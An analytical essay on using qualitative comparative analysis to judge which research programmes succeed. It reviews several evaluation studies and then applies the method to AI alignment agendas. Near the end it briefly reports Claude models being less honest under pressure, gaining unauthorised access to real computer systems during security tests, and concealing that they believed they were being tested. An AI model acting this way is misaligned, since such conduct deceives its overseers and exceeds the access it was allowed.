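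Whether the recipe needs all four conditions is less clear. In the parsimonious solution, `demand*communication` covers the same eight successes and no failures, and so does `demand*engagement*influence`. The evaluators kept all four conditions because they preferred the intermediate solution and assumed that every condition helps. The 20 projects do not show that engagement or influence adds anything once a project has demand and good communication.

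### Conditions that may result from success

A more serious problem is that some conditions are hard to tell apart from uptake itself. In Ahmedabad, the evidence for influence on debates included at least four other cities' interest in tackling heat in a similar way. That interest came after Ahmedabad had adopted its plan, so it was partly a result of the success it was supposed to explain.

The overlap is even closer in a project by the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre, which designed games to teach decision-makers about climate risks. A session at the White House appears in both the evidence for influence and the account of uptake.

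Other conditions have the same weakness. A project could get the top score for engagement partly because policymakers asked for its results after it had ended. After the first analysis, the evaluators decided that the threshold for engagement was too low and counted only projects with that top score. Scholz and colleagues write that alignment during a project often depends on the project's success in influencing policy.

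A funder choosing between proposals cannot know whether a project will influence international debates. Demand is more useful because a funder can look for it at the start, and it was also a good indicator of success on its own. Eight of the ten projects with demand succeeded, compared with two of the ten without it. However, the demand score for the games project relied partly on hindsight. Its proposal showed only implicit interest from policymakers, but the evaluators scored demand as high because a United Nations office later played an active part.

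The people who scored the projects also knew a lot about their outcomes. One researcher did the scoring, a second and sometimes a third checked it, and the team settled disagreements by discussion, drawing on the project manager's experience. Scholz and colleagues acknowledge a risk of bias because some coders had also helped to develop the theory.

The evaluators were surprised that earlier relationships between researchers and policymakers did not appear in any recipe. Six of the ten projects with such relationships succeeded, compared with four of the ten without, which is weak evidence either way. But the Ahmedabad case suggests that relationships can matter without appearing in a recipe. The researchers' early contact with the city created the demand, and once a recipe includes demand, the analysis treats whatever produced it as redundant.

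### Improving a model through repeated analyses

Evaluators can learn from a flawed first analysis and run another. Krupnik, Szczucka and colleagues (2023) did this with Polish subsidies for company research and development in *The potential of consecutive qualitative comparative analysis as a systematic strategy*. They counted a company as successful if it earned income from the product or process it had developed with the subsidy.

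| Model | Companies | Conditions | Recipes | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 2a | 89 | 7 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 2b | 34 | 6, mostly merged from others | 7 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

In the first model, companies succeeded if they had more staff than the smallest firms and had already brought new products to market. This fitted earlier research, which suggested that subsidies mostly help companies that already have an advantage. But some very small and inexperienced companies also succeeded. Interviews showed that the evaluators had measured income too early, since many companies were likely to earn something from their projects later. The companies also mentioned conditions that the model left out, such as how important the project was to their strategy.

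For the second study, Krupnik and colleagues turned to an older subsidy programme, whose projects had ended three years earlier. They reviewed 69 papers to find better conditions and used the agency's records to build model 2a. Its seven recipes were hard to interpret. For example, having a subcontractor seemed to matter, but the evaluators could not tell from the records why. The model's coverage was low, partly because they ignored any combination found in only one company.

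They then asked all the companies for interviews, and the 34 that agreed became the cases for model 2b. The interviews produced so many new conditions that the evaluators had to merge them. For instance, a company counted as "experienced in research and development" only if it had experience of research projects, of selling the results and of similar products. The evaluators reduced 13 conditions to six, which cut the number of possible combinations from 8,192 to 64.

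The seven new recipes were easier to understand. Krupnik and colleagues sorted them into two groups. "Pragmatic entrepreneurs" built on existing customers and familiar products. "Motivated learners" lacked experience but made up for it by working formally with universities or other partners. This result is more useful than the finding that strong companies do well, because it suggests how a weaker company might succeed.

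The rise in consistency from 0.75 to 0.96 does not show that the theory passed a series of tests, because the cases, conditions and definitions all changed between the first and last models. The companies in model 2b were a subset of those in model 2a and had volunteered for interviews, which companies with a success to talk about may have been keener to do. Krupnik and colleagues say that many other models would have fitted well too, and that they chose between them partly from their knowledge of the companies. Having seven recipes for only 34 companies gave them a lot of freedom in that choice.

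Krupnik and colleagues recognise that evaluators can compare their results over time if they keep the same definitions, but that any mistakes in those definitions also remain. Evaluators can learn more by improving the definitions, but then they cannot easily tell whether a new recipe reflects the new cases or the new definitions. Krupnik and colleagues advise putting consistent definitions first when checking an earlier result and being more flexible when developing a theory.

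### Changing the definition of success

Calignano and Winsents (2023) show most clearly how much the definition of success matters. In *Relations between academic reputation and innovation networks*, they asked whether a university needed a good reputation to take part often in Horizon 2020, the European Union's research funding programme for 2014 to 2020. They analysed Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom separately, with about 80, 36 and 159 universities respectively. They counted a university as successful if it was in the top quarter of its country by number of participations.

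A university counted as having a good reputation if it appeared in a ranking of the world's top 700. The other five conditions were its size, its share of foreign staff, its share of science and technology graduates, its region's wealth, and its region's high-technology industry. Almost all the data came from 2013, before Horizon 2020 began. This is a clear improvement on the CDKN study, because participation in the programme could not have affected the scores.

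Reputation passed the usual test for a necessary condition in Italy and the United Kingdom, with a consistency of 0.95 in each. In Italy, that is 18 of the 19 most active universities. In Sweden, reputation fell short at 0.78, or seven of nine. Calignano and Winsents report reputation in all the Italian recipes, three of the four Swedish ones and four of the five British ones. Each Swedish recipe covered only two universities, so their details deserve little weight.

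Calignano and Winsents then counted every university in the top half of its country as a success. Reputation was no longer a necessary condition in any country. Its consistency was 0.51 in Italy and 0.71 in the United Kingdom. They conclude that reputation matters less for moderate participation than for very high participation.

That may be true, but the result was almost inevitable because only 20 Italian universities were in the ranking, while there were about 39 successes under the new definition. All the ranked universities succeeded, but reputation still could not have a consistency above 0.51. The British figure could not exceed about 0.78 for the same reason. The number of successes roughly doubled while the number of universities with a good reputation stayed the same, so consistency fell even though the ranked universities were no less successful. A fairer comparison would have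 relaxed the definition of reputation as well, perhaps by using a longer ranking.

Using 2013 data also does not rule out that participation builds reputation. The European Union had been running such programmes since 1984, and universities that did well in the earlier ones may have gained a better reputation and the contacts they needed for Horizon 2020.

*When the marketplace comes to the research laboratory* (Audretsch and Hutmacher, 2025) examined 46 Australian research centres that received public funding between 2013 and 2021. To measure success, it calculated how efficiently each centre turned its resources into technology transfer, meaning the movement of research into practical use. A fuzzy-set analysis then found three combinations of conditions associated with high efficiency and five associated with low efficiency.

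Audretsch and Hutmacher highlight female directors as an important part of the recipes for high efficiency. Working with several outside partners appeared in recipes for low efficiency, as did the use of research students and postdoctoral researchers. These findings concern efficiency rather than total impact, so a large centre with many partners could transfer more technology than a small one and still count as less efficient. The efficiency method compares each centre with the best performers in the group, so adding or removing a few centres can change the scores of the others. A funder who wants a method to reach users, regardless of the resources used, would need to analyse a different outcome.

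### Working with the people who ran the projects

Few people know both QCA and the projects being evaluated. Pattyn, Molenveld and Befani (2018), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis as an Evaluation Tool*, describe how they dealt with this problem in an evaluation for Hivos, a Dutch development organisation whose funds paid for investigative journalism in Kenya and Tanzania. Hivos wanted to know why some articles and broadcasts led politicians, businesses or charities to respond while others had no effect.

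The evaluation covered 43 media products in Kenya and 217 in Tanzania, less than half of those the funds had supported, because the evaluators could use only products with complete information. They compared the products on ten conditions, including the journalist's education, the reach of the outlet and whether the story exposed wrongdoing. They found three combinations of conditions associated with a response from powerful people or organisations in Kenya and eight in Tanzania. For the lack of a response, they found five combinations in Kenya and eleven in Tanzania.

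Local staff were sceptical at first, because they were used to evaluations that judged whether a programme had worked. The evaluators ran a short training course to explain that they wanted to learn why results differed, and that they needed to study failures as much as successes. They also consulted the staff throughout, from choosing the conditions to interpreting the results.

The first set of conditions mostly described the journalists and how widely their work had spread. A trial analysis put products with very different results in the same rows of the truth table. When the evaluators looked at those products, they realised they had left out the content of the stories, such as whether the topic was a major public issue. Pattyn and colleagues regard resolving such contradictions as one of the main ways people learn from the method.

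They advise evaluators to collect data on many possible conditions from the start, because there is rarely time or money for a second round. This is sensible, but it makes it easier to keep adding conditions until the contradictions disappear, so evaluators who do this should report every condition they collected data on.

The other practical lessons are mostly about scoring:

- **Thresholds.** The evaluators first planned to count a diploma as high education. Almost every Kenyan journalist had one, so they raised the threshold to a bachelor's degree. This gave them enough variation to analyse, but it also changed the meaning of the condition.
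- **Self-reporting.** Journalists rated how strongly their own stories focused on wrongdoing. Pattyn and colleagues admit that scoring the stories themselves would have been more objective, but they lacked the time and money.
- **Several outcomes.** Hivos later asked about responses from ordinary citizens as well. The evaluators reused the conditions they had chosen for powerful people, and the resulting recipes explained very little. A new outcome needs its own conditions.

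The evaluators also relied on local staff to make sense of the results. In Tanzania, long experience as a journalist was associated with the lack of a response, but the analysis could not show why. The finding matched the staff's impression that experience is not the same as talent. They explained that many older journalists had trained under a repressive political system, which still affected how they wrote, and that some were unwilling to take advice from mentors. It is easy to find an explanation once the result is known, so this one may be wrong, but it gave Hivos something to check. In the CDKN study, the evaluators dropped political stability from the analysis when its result made no sense to them, so they learned nothing from it.

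Scholz and colleagues, by contrast, knew the projects but had little experience of QCA. They needed outside help with the software and found few guides that a beginner could follow. They also found that evaluators have to wait for policymakers to use the research, and by then the staff who remember unrecorded details may have left. Projects old enough to judge may no longer be typical either. Most of the 20 in the study dated from 2010 to 2012, before CDKN changed how it chose and managed research. Policymakers may also be reluctant to say what influenced them.

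Careful scoring took so much work that Scholz and colleagues recommend QCA only for organisations that already collect most of the necessary data. They think its main value is that it makes people examine their assumptions, and they would treat its results as one piece of evidence among several.

### Changes in practice and tests on new cases

The studies seem to have changed evaluators' thinking more than funders' decisions. Scholz and colleagues hoped their results would help CDKN revise its guidelines for commissioning research, but the main recipe mostly matched what CDKN already looked for in proposals. They report no change to the guidelines. INTRAC, the training organisation that led CDKN's evaluation work, used the study's conditions as a teaching example in its 2017 guide to QCA.

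At Hivos, the search for missing conditions led local staff to question their theory of how journalism leads to action, though Pattyn and colleagues do not describe any resulting change in what the funds supported. The clearest practical change was in Poland, where evaluators responded to problems with the first analysis by measuring success at a later point in time for the next one.

None of these four studies tested a finished recipe on new cases. Calignano and Winsents came closest by running the same analysis in three countries. Their finding about reputation held in two, but each country had its own set of recipes. Krupnik and colleagues hope that others will test their model on different subsidies.

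In *Multiple Pathways to Policy Impact*, Befani (2013) began with a theory of how campaigning organisations come to use research findings, then tested it on 40 cases with both QCA and a statistical method. Testing a broad theory this way is less demanding than predicting which new cases will succeed.

CDKN was well placed to make such predictions because Scholz and colleagues expected to add 15 to 20 projects each year. To test `demand*communication`, they could have fixed the thresholds, scored the new projects before anyone knew about uptake, and predicted success for every project with both conditions. If the same share of projects had both conditions as in the first study, there would have been six to eight of them each year. With half of all projects succeeding, six successes out of six would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so one year of new projects could have provided a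 real test.

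## From a recipe to a causal claim

Even a recipe that correctly predicts new cases may not identify causes. Suppose the new programmes with close ties to a developer and a cheap method (`T*C`) all had their methods adopted too. Developers might be seeking out programmes whose methods they already intend to use. The ties would then result from the developers' plans to adopt, and a funder who paid for more ties would not increase adoption.

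### Description or causal inference

Rubinson and Ragin say that researchers mostly use QCA to investigate causes, but the technique is descriptive. It shows which combinations of conditions occur with an outcome in a given set of cases, but not why. In their view, causal inference is possible only within individual cases, so researchers often combine QCA with case studies.

This position is easy to defend for the conservative solution, which only describes the twelve invented programmes, but harder to defend for the shorter solutions, which depend on assumptions about combinations no programme has had. Rubinson and Ragin regard such assumptions as thought experiments that draw on the researcher's knowledge. If so, the causal part of the result comes from the researcher, not the technique.

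Baumgartner and Thiem treat QCA as a procedure for causal inference. *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested* notes that hundreds of researchers have used it for this purpose, and argues that checking whether the procedure is correct requires artificial data. Baumgartner also states what must be true for a recipe to be causal, including that unmeasured causes do not vary between cases. Readers therefore know what they are assuming, but they cannot use the truth table to check whether unmeasured causes vary.

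The two sides partly disagree about what a cause is. In *Beyond Mill*, Seawright places Baumgartner in a tradition going back to David Hume, which defines causation as a regular pattern across cases. On that definition, comparing cases is essential and studying a single case reveals little. The rival tradition defines a cause by what would have happened in the same case without it.

Schneider and Rohlfing (2014), in *Case studies nested in fuzzy-set QCA on sufficiency*, use this second definition and reject Baumgartner's view that only the parsimonious solution can be causal. They argue that a researcher should drop a condition because there is a good theoretical reason to think it makes no difference, not because dropping it shortens the formula.

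### Are the assumptions weaker than those of regression?

Seawright (2005), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis vis-à-vis Regression*, argues that QCA's assumptions are at least as strong as those of regression, although supporters of QCA have presented it as needing fewer. The article's example uses eight conditions to analyse the success of left-wing parties in Latin American elections between 1980 and 1996.

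One assumption is that each condition begins to matter at the threshold the researcher has chosen. None of the recipes for left-wing success allowed for rich countries with strong unions until Seawright lowered the threshold for electoral success from about 15% of the vote to 5%, after which one did. This example is a little unfair, because winning 5% of the vote is a different outcome from winning 15% and could well have different causes.

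The assumption about missing conditions is more troubling. Crisp-set QCA treats all cases in a truth-table row as causally identical, so Seawright concludes that the researcher must have included every relevant condition. Regression can still work when causes are missing, as long as they are unrelated to the included ones. Leaving out three conditions about workers and unions reduced the Latin American solution from eleven recipes to four and eliminated the recipe for left-wing success in rich countries in recession.

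Supporters could reply that researchers who know their cases will include the right conditions. Seawright answers that users of regression can draw on the same knowledge, and that nobody can include a cause that nobody has discovered. The requirement that no cause be missing is slightly overstated, since a cause that is the same in every case cannot explain why the cases differ. But research programmes differ in many ways that no coder has recorded.

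Finally, both methods need the assumption that an association reflects causation. Left-wing success might have influenced some of the conditions, or something else might have produced both. Rohlfing and Schneider (2014) accept that reverse causation and common causes threaten QCA, and that its users have hardly dealt with them. They were replying to a critic who compared five QCA studies of public policy with six quantitative ones and judged QCA unsuitable. They blame researchers' habits rather than the method, and see no reason why QCA can't be used with random assignment.

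That may be right in principle, but nobody can randomly assign ties to a dozen finished programmes. Whichever side is right about QCA, the researcher will have to study what happened within the cases.

### Choosing which programmes to study

Schneider and Rohlfing sort cases by whether they have a recipe and whether they have the outcome.

| Type of case | Recipe | Outcome | What a case study can show |
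|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Yes | Yes | Whether each condition mattered, and how the recipe led to the outcome |
| Deviant | Yes | No | Which condition the recipe lacks |
| Unexplained success | No | Yes | Which recipe the solution lacks |

They illustrate the types with a study of constitutional limits on governments in 43 democracies. Its two recipes had a combined consistency of 0.75, which meets a common minimum, and a coverage of 0.80. But only five countries were typical cases, which fully support the solution. Another five, including Belgium, contradicted it outright because they had a recipe but not the outcome. Eight had the outcome without either recipe.

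Schneider and Rohlfing recommend starting with typical cases, because there is little point in repairing a recipe that fails even there. For each condition in the recipe, the researcher asks whether the outcome would have occurred if that condition had been absent and the others present. The case should fit only one recipe. Hungary fitted both, so removing a condition from one recipe would have left the other in place, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the condition did not matter.

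In a deviant case, the researcher looks for something the case lacked. Schneider and Rohlfing suppose, for the sake of argument, that constitutional limits also require a unitary state, which Belgium is not. To justify adding that condition, the researcher would also need grounds for believing that a unitary Belgium would have had such limits. As with contradictions, it makes sense to rule out a coding error or a badly placed threshold first.

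Among the invented programmes, programme 1 is a good typical case for `T*C`. It had no outside pressure, so it fits only that recipe. The researcher would ask whether the developer would have adopted the method without the ties, and then whether it would have adopted an expensive method. Two failures help answer these questions. Programme 9 differed from programme 1 only in lacking ties, and programme 7 only in having an expensive method. Programme 3 would be a poorer choice, because no other programme matches it in everything except ties.

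If the researcher has coded only ties, cost and measurable progress, the solution is `T*C`, which leaves programme 6's success unexplained. Programme 6 shares its row with programmes 10 and 11, which failed, so the researcher should look for something that only programme 6 had, such as a regulator's demand. Outside pressure belongs in the analysis if the developer would have ignored the method without that demand, but if the developer had already planned to use it, the researcher has to keep looking.

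None of the invented programmes is deviant, because every programme with a recipe succeeded. If the developer had only announced that it would use programme 4's method, programme 4 would be deviant.

### Tracing the process inside a case

Process tracing checks step by step whether the supposed mechanism operated in a particular case. The researcher writes down the steps, decides what evidence each would have left, and then looks for it. For programme 1, the steps might be:

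1. The programme's staff showed early results to a team at the developer.
2. The team tried the method on an internal model.
3. It found that the method cost little to run.
4. A manager approved the method for a released model.

Dated messages, test logs, cost estimates and minutes could confirm these steps or refute the explanation. If they show that a manager approved the method before anyone at the developer had met the programme's staff, the ties did not lead to adoption.

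The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how likely it would be under each explanation. Rohlfing and Schneider note that researchers increasingly use Bayes' theorem to assess this. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% probability that ties mattered for programme 1. A message from the developer's engineers crediting the programme's staff might have a 40% chance of turning up if ties mattered, and a 5% chance if they did not. Finding it raises the probability that ties mattered to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. Searching without finding it lowers the probability only to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.95), or 39%, because most such conversations leave no record.

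The evaluators of the Flemish training courses planned to use QCA and then process tracing. They surveyed participants in ten courses before and after the training. Of 203 participants, only about 50 gave complete enough answers for the analysis. The evaluators wanted to trace how support from colleagues leads an employee to use new skills, a process they divided into 14 parts. Using the QCA results, they identified two employees who shared the same recipe and context, which made them good candidates for tracing.

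The evaluators saw a danger in conditions that a case can meet in more than one way. For example, colleagues can support an employee by helping to improve what the employee learned or by encouraging the employee to use it. If either had counted as support, two employees with the same score might have reached the same result through different processes, and tracing one process would have revealed little about the other. The evaluators therefore counted support as present only when colleagues did both. When they described this design in 2020, they did not report the results of the tracing.

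The rubric for close ties suggested earlier has this problem, because a programme can score 0.67 by receiving either money or access to unreleased models. Money might lead to adoption because the developer wants a return on it, while access might help the researchers build something that works on the developer's systems. A researcher who plans to trace these processes should score money and access separately, even though this adds a condition.

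The Flemish evaluators concentrated on whether the whole process took place. Schneider and Rohlfing also want a judgement about whether the outcome would have happened without the mechanism. That judgement is useful for research programmes, since a developer's staff might have had long discussions with a programme about a method they would have used anyway.

### Peace Corps projects in Georgia

Dershem, Komakhidze and Berianidze (2023), in *Simple but not simplistic*, used a rubric, then QCA, then process tracing to evaluate 270 small projects that United States Peace Corps volunteers ran in Georgia between 2010 and 2019. The projects included youth camps, school science labs and business training, and each could cost at most $2,500.

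The evaluators and programme staff first wrote a rubric that gave most weight to whether the community would keep the work going. They rated 21 projects excellent and 61 good, and counted these 82 as successes. The other 188 were adequate or poor.

The evaluators chose 12 successes and 18 failures for the QCA. Staff and others involved in the projects had suggested 40 possible conditions, which the evaluators cut to ten. Ten conditions make 1,024 combinations, and the 30 projects covered 28 of them. Only two combinations contained more than one project, so a table without contradictions would arise by chance about one time in four.

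The main recipe has five conditions:

- *assessment*: someone assessed the community's needs first.
- *skills*: the project mainly taught skills instead of buying equipment or repairing buildings.
- *trainer*: a qualified local person did the teaching.
- *backing*: an influential local person supported the project.
- *administration*: the volunteer had local help with paperwork and logistics.

Five of the 12 successes had all five conditions, and no failure did. The parsimonious recipe, `assessment*trainer`, uses only two of those conditions and fits six successes and no failures. The evaluators chose the longer recipe because programme staff thought it closer to their experience. Data from the 30 projects do not show that the three extra conditions add anything. Even the shorter recipe came from a search through ten conditions, which weakens the evidence from its perfect record.

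Dershem and colleagues also report a recipe for failure, which combines no needs assessment with no special effort to attract participants. It covers 14 of the 18 failures, but three successes fit it too.

The evaluators then traced two of the five typical cases, a youth camp and a youth empowerment project. They picked the camp because its records were detailed, then used software to find the most similar successful case. They concluded that the needs assessment came first and shaped the training, after which the other three conditions worked together.

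The camp fits this account well. A local organisation's yearly research had found that girls aged 13 to 17 needed health information, and the organisation designed the camp around that need. The other project fits less well because the needs assessment was the project itself, and the young people received their first training before carrying it out.

Both projects also had a well-established local partner, one with about 20 years of experience and the other with 12. A partner like this could supply the trainers, contacts and administrative help, and would probably know what young people needed. The five conditions may therefore all be signs of a strong partner. The evaluators made this harder to test by choosing two similar projects.

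Dershem and colleagues also examined the seven successes that did not fit the recipe. Three had volunteers who spoke Georgian well enough to teach without a local trainer. Two had no needs assessment but addressed youth unemployment, which was already a well-known problem.

These explanations are plausible, but Schneider and Rohlfing's rules would require checking them against the failures, and the evaluators did not report doing so. Four failed projects also had every condition except the needs assessment, and two of those were about employability too, so a well-known need was probably not enough to replace an assessment. Two other failures lacked only the local trainer. The evaluators could have easily tested the language explanation by finding out how well the volunteers in those two projects spoke Georgian.

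### Other methods for about a dozen cases

Paired comparison uses two cases that are alike in most respects but differ in the supposed cause. It needs little data, but its central assumption is very strong. Comparing programme 1 with programme 9 gives the effect of ties only if programme 1, without its ties, would have had exactly the same result as programme 9.

Seawright illustrates the difficulty by comparing two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard Jr. Koch was more open about his politics, perhaps because Menard owns a chain of shops that customers could boycott. But the two men also differ in family background, home city and social circle, and nobody knows how much each difference matters. The same criticism applies to QCA with few cases, since the evidence that ties matter is a comparison of programmes 1 and 2 with programme 9.

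Seawright still recommends paired comparison for sharpening concepts, seeing whether a cause in one case also operates elsewhere, and developing ideas about what strengthens or weakens its effect. Paired comparison is better than QCA when two cases are unusually alike and the rest are not really comparable. For example, one developer might have considered two methods from the same team in the same month and adopted only one.

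Another option is to trace the process in every case, which is called large-N qualitative analysis when there are many cases. For the twelve programmes, the researcher would check whether the proposed mechanism operated in each success and find where the process stopped in each failure. This can reveal things QCA would miss. Suppose ties led to adoption in three of the four programmes with `T*C`, but in the fourth the developer had already chosen the method. QCA would still give the recipe a consistency of 1, whereas tracing would show that it explains only three of the four adoptions.

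To trace every case, the researcher needs dated records or reliable interviews for nearly all of them and has to apply the same standard of evidence to each. Developers may refuse to share such records. When the records are available, tracing every case is probably better than QCA for a dozen programmes, because that number is manageable and the results do not depend on filling a truth table. QCA is more useful when the researcher knows the main features of each programme but little about how developers made their decisions.

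A researcher could easily end up with only successful cases, because developers rarely announce which methods they considered and rejected. Analytic induction is an option in this situation. The researcher proposes an explanation and checks it against one success after another. When a case does not fit, the researcher changes the explanation or narrows the definition of the outcome. *Core Features of Generalized Analytic Induction* (Ragin, 2023) presents a generalised form of the method.

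Suppose a researcher knew only about the successful programmes, 1 to 6, and began with the idea that developers adopt cheap methods. Programme 6 had an expensive one, so the researcher might separate voluntary adoption from adoption under outside pressure. Programmes 1 to 4 would then form one group, sharing close ties and a cheap method, and programmes 5 and 6 would form another, sharing measurable progress. These groups match the recipes from QCA, and the researcher would have found them without looking at any failed programmes. But the successes alone could not show that four of the six failed programmes also had measurable progress.

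## Applying the method to alignment agendas and organisations

An alignment agenda has much vaguer boundaries than a youth camp in Georgia or a news story in Kenya. The *Methodology* of Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a yearly survey of the field, calls an agenda a "messy many-to-many relation" of papers and organisations. Papers may belong together because they use similar methods, have similar aims or have authors who follow the same leaders. Anthropic's attempt to trace the circuits inside its models is a fairly coherent agenda, while the everyday work of adjusting a model until it behaves better is a huge one with no leader.

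A researcher using QCA here therefore has to decide whether a case is an agenda, an organisation or a single method.

### Agendas, organisations or methods

The latest edition of the survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, covers the year to November 2025 and describes 74 agendas. Fourteen are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and twelve are about evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do.

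The total depends on how finely each survey divides the field. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of events since 2005, sorts the whole field, including governance, into just 18 directions. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* puts learning from human feedback and training on a written constitution under one heading, which would turn two possible cases into one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is more recent than any of these and had more than 100 contributors, but it lists research problems, not groups of people working on them.

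Many of the 74 agendas are too young to judge, and some have no method that a developer could adopt. A list of current work also leaves out most of the failures a study needs, so a researcher should check the survey's separate "graveyard" of inactive agendas and its earlier editions. The surveyors spent only about two hours on each entry, and one reader complained that the entry on his group's work listed outputs under invented titles. The survey is a good place to find candidates, but scoring them requires better evidence.

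Organisations are easier to list than agendas. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected papers from 35 AI safety labs, and the genealogy dataset includes 129 actors of all kinds. But the list of labs mixes developers, such as Anthropic and Meta, with policy groups, a forecasting institute and a series of workshops. Most of the new organisations are also too young to judge. The dataset records 24 founded in 2024, and a three-year rule would rule those out until 2027.

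It is also hard to give an organisation a single outcome. Anthropic works on interpretability, constitutions and evaluations at once, and might succeed with one and fail with another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed its focus in 2013, 2018 and 2024, so its scores would depend on the year assessed.

The outcome is clearest when each case is a single method, such as a particular way of detecting lies, because a developer either used it on a released model or did not. There are also hundreds of methods to choose from.

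| Case | Candidates | Clarity of the outcome | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 18 to 74, before removing unsuitable ones | Often poor, because a developer may adopt one tool and ignore the rest | Agendas share people, funders and aims |
| Organisation | 35 labs in one list | Poor, because most large ones pursue several agendas | Organisations write papers together |
| Method | Hundreds | Best, if developers disclose what they use | Weakest, because one team may produce several methods |

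### Shared staff, funders and ideas

Comparing cases is less informative when the cases influence one another. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who pointed out in 1889 that two societies may have the same custom because one copied it from the other.

Alignment research overlaps heavily across organisations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 paper that sets out what one agenda should do next, has authors at Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, MIT, Harvard and several other places. A study that counted these organisations as separate cases would count much of the same work repeatedly.

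Agendas also have similar aims. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* matches agendas to 13 problems they might help solve. It links 29 agendas to the danger that a model's goals will fail to carry over to new situations, and 26 to the danger that a very capable system will fool its supervisors. It makes 128 links in all, nearly two for each agenda.

Funders create further connections. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provided about $177 million of the $764 million in individual grants that the genealogy dataset records. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. All 60 recipients therefore have an indirect tie to a developer.

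The outcomes are also connected, because only a few companies train the most capable models. If one of them hires a safety team that likes trying new things, the outcomes for several agendas may change from 0 to 1 together.

All four of the invented programmes with close ties and a cheap method succeeded, which would happen by chance 3% of the time if the twelve outcomes were independent. But the table of scores would look the same if programmes 1 and 2 came from one team and always succeeded or failed together, and programmes 3 and 4 did the same in a second team. There would then be ten independent outcomes, four of them successes, and both teams would succeed by chance 28 times in 210, or 13% of the time.

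A researcher can reduce the problem, but not remove it, by choosing at most one case from each team. It would help to record each case's main staff, funders and adopting developers, and then to repeat the analysis leaving out one connected group at a time.

### Adoption and lower risk

Funders of alignment research ultimately want to reduce the risk from advanced AI, but nobody can yet observe whether an agenda has done that. The worst outcomes they fear have not happened, and their absence so far does not show which research helped prevent them.

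Developers argue for their risk estimates instead of measuring risk directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger from misaligned models through eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. A researcher could not code this assessment as a 1 or a 0 for each agenda.

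Measured behaviour is a little closer to risk. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had the best results so far on its automated behavioural audit. But developers change many things between models, so a better result does not show which agenda produced it. Better behaviour can also coincide with rising risk. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming better aligned on several measures, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes that come with greater capability.

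The outcome therefore has to be something more immediate, such as adoption, which leaves a gap between what the study explains and what the funder wants. For example, Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Yet in September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It attributes this to poor operational security and two alignment problems, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

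These incidents show that a method can score 1 for adoption while the problem it addresses remains. The constitution may still have helped, because nobody knows how the models would have behaved without it. A developer may also adopt two methods that fail in the same situations, so the second adds little protection.

Adoption also has the opposite fault, because an agenda that no developer has adopted may still turn out to be important. Many alignment researchers are preparing for systems that do not exist yet. If their methods are unnecessary for present models, developers have little reason to use them now, and scoring the agenda 0 would penalise the researchers for working ahead. Such an agenda is unfinished and should stay out of the analysis until developers have had a fair chance to use its results.

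Falling activity is also a poor sign of failure. In the genealogy dataset, the last event under "reward modelling" dates from 2017, but the work continued under the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback", and developers now use it routinely.

### A trial coding of six agendas

Six well-known agendas are enough to show how difficult the scoring is, but far too few for an analysis. The conditions are the same as for the invented programmes. T means people at a frontier developer took part in the work before adoption. C means the method needs few resources compared with training the model. M means researchers can measure progress, and P means someone outside the developers pressed for the method before they adopted it. Adoption counts if it had happened by December 2026.

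This drops the three-year limit used for the invented programmes, because that limit would code learning from human feedback, probably the most widely adopted method in the field, as a failure. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published their main early paper on the method in 2017. OpenAI made models trained this way the default for its business customers in January 2022, four and a half years later.

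Question marks show disputed scores.

| Agenda | T | C | M | P | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 1 | 1? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Training on a written constitution | 1 | 1 | 1? | 0 | 1 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 1 | 1? | 1? | 0 | 1? |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 1 | 1 | 1? | 1? | 1 |
| Debate | 1 | 0? | 1 | 0 | 0? |
| Agent foundations | 0 | 0? | 0 | 0 | 0? |

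**Learning from human feedback.** People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers' own staff did much of the early work. Progress is easy to measure because people can say whether they prefer the new answers. The method costs little compared with training a large model, but it needs a steady supply of paid human judgements, so another coder could code it as expensive. There was commercial demand for more helpful models, but no clear outside demand for this method.

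Anthropic introduced training on a written constitution in 2022, partly to replace some human judgements with a model's own. It now tests its models on how well they follow the constitution, and Opus 5 did particularly well. The score for measurable progress is open to dispute because Anthropic wrote both the constitution and the test. Anthropic also developed the method before adopting it, so the condition "close ties to a developer" is true by definition and explains very little.

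Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done much of this work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, which counts as adoption under the definition used here. The tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

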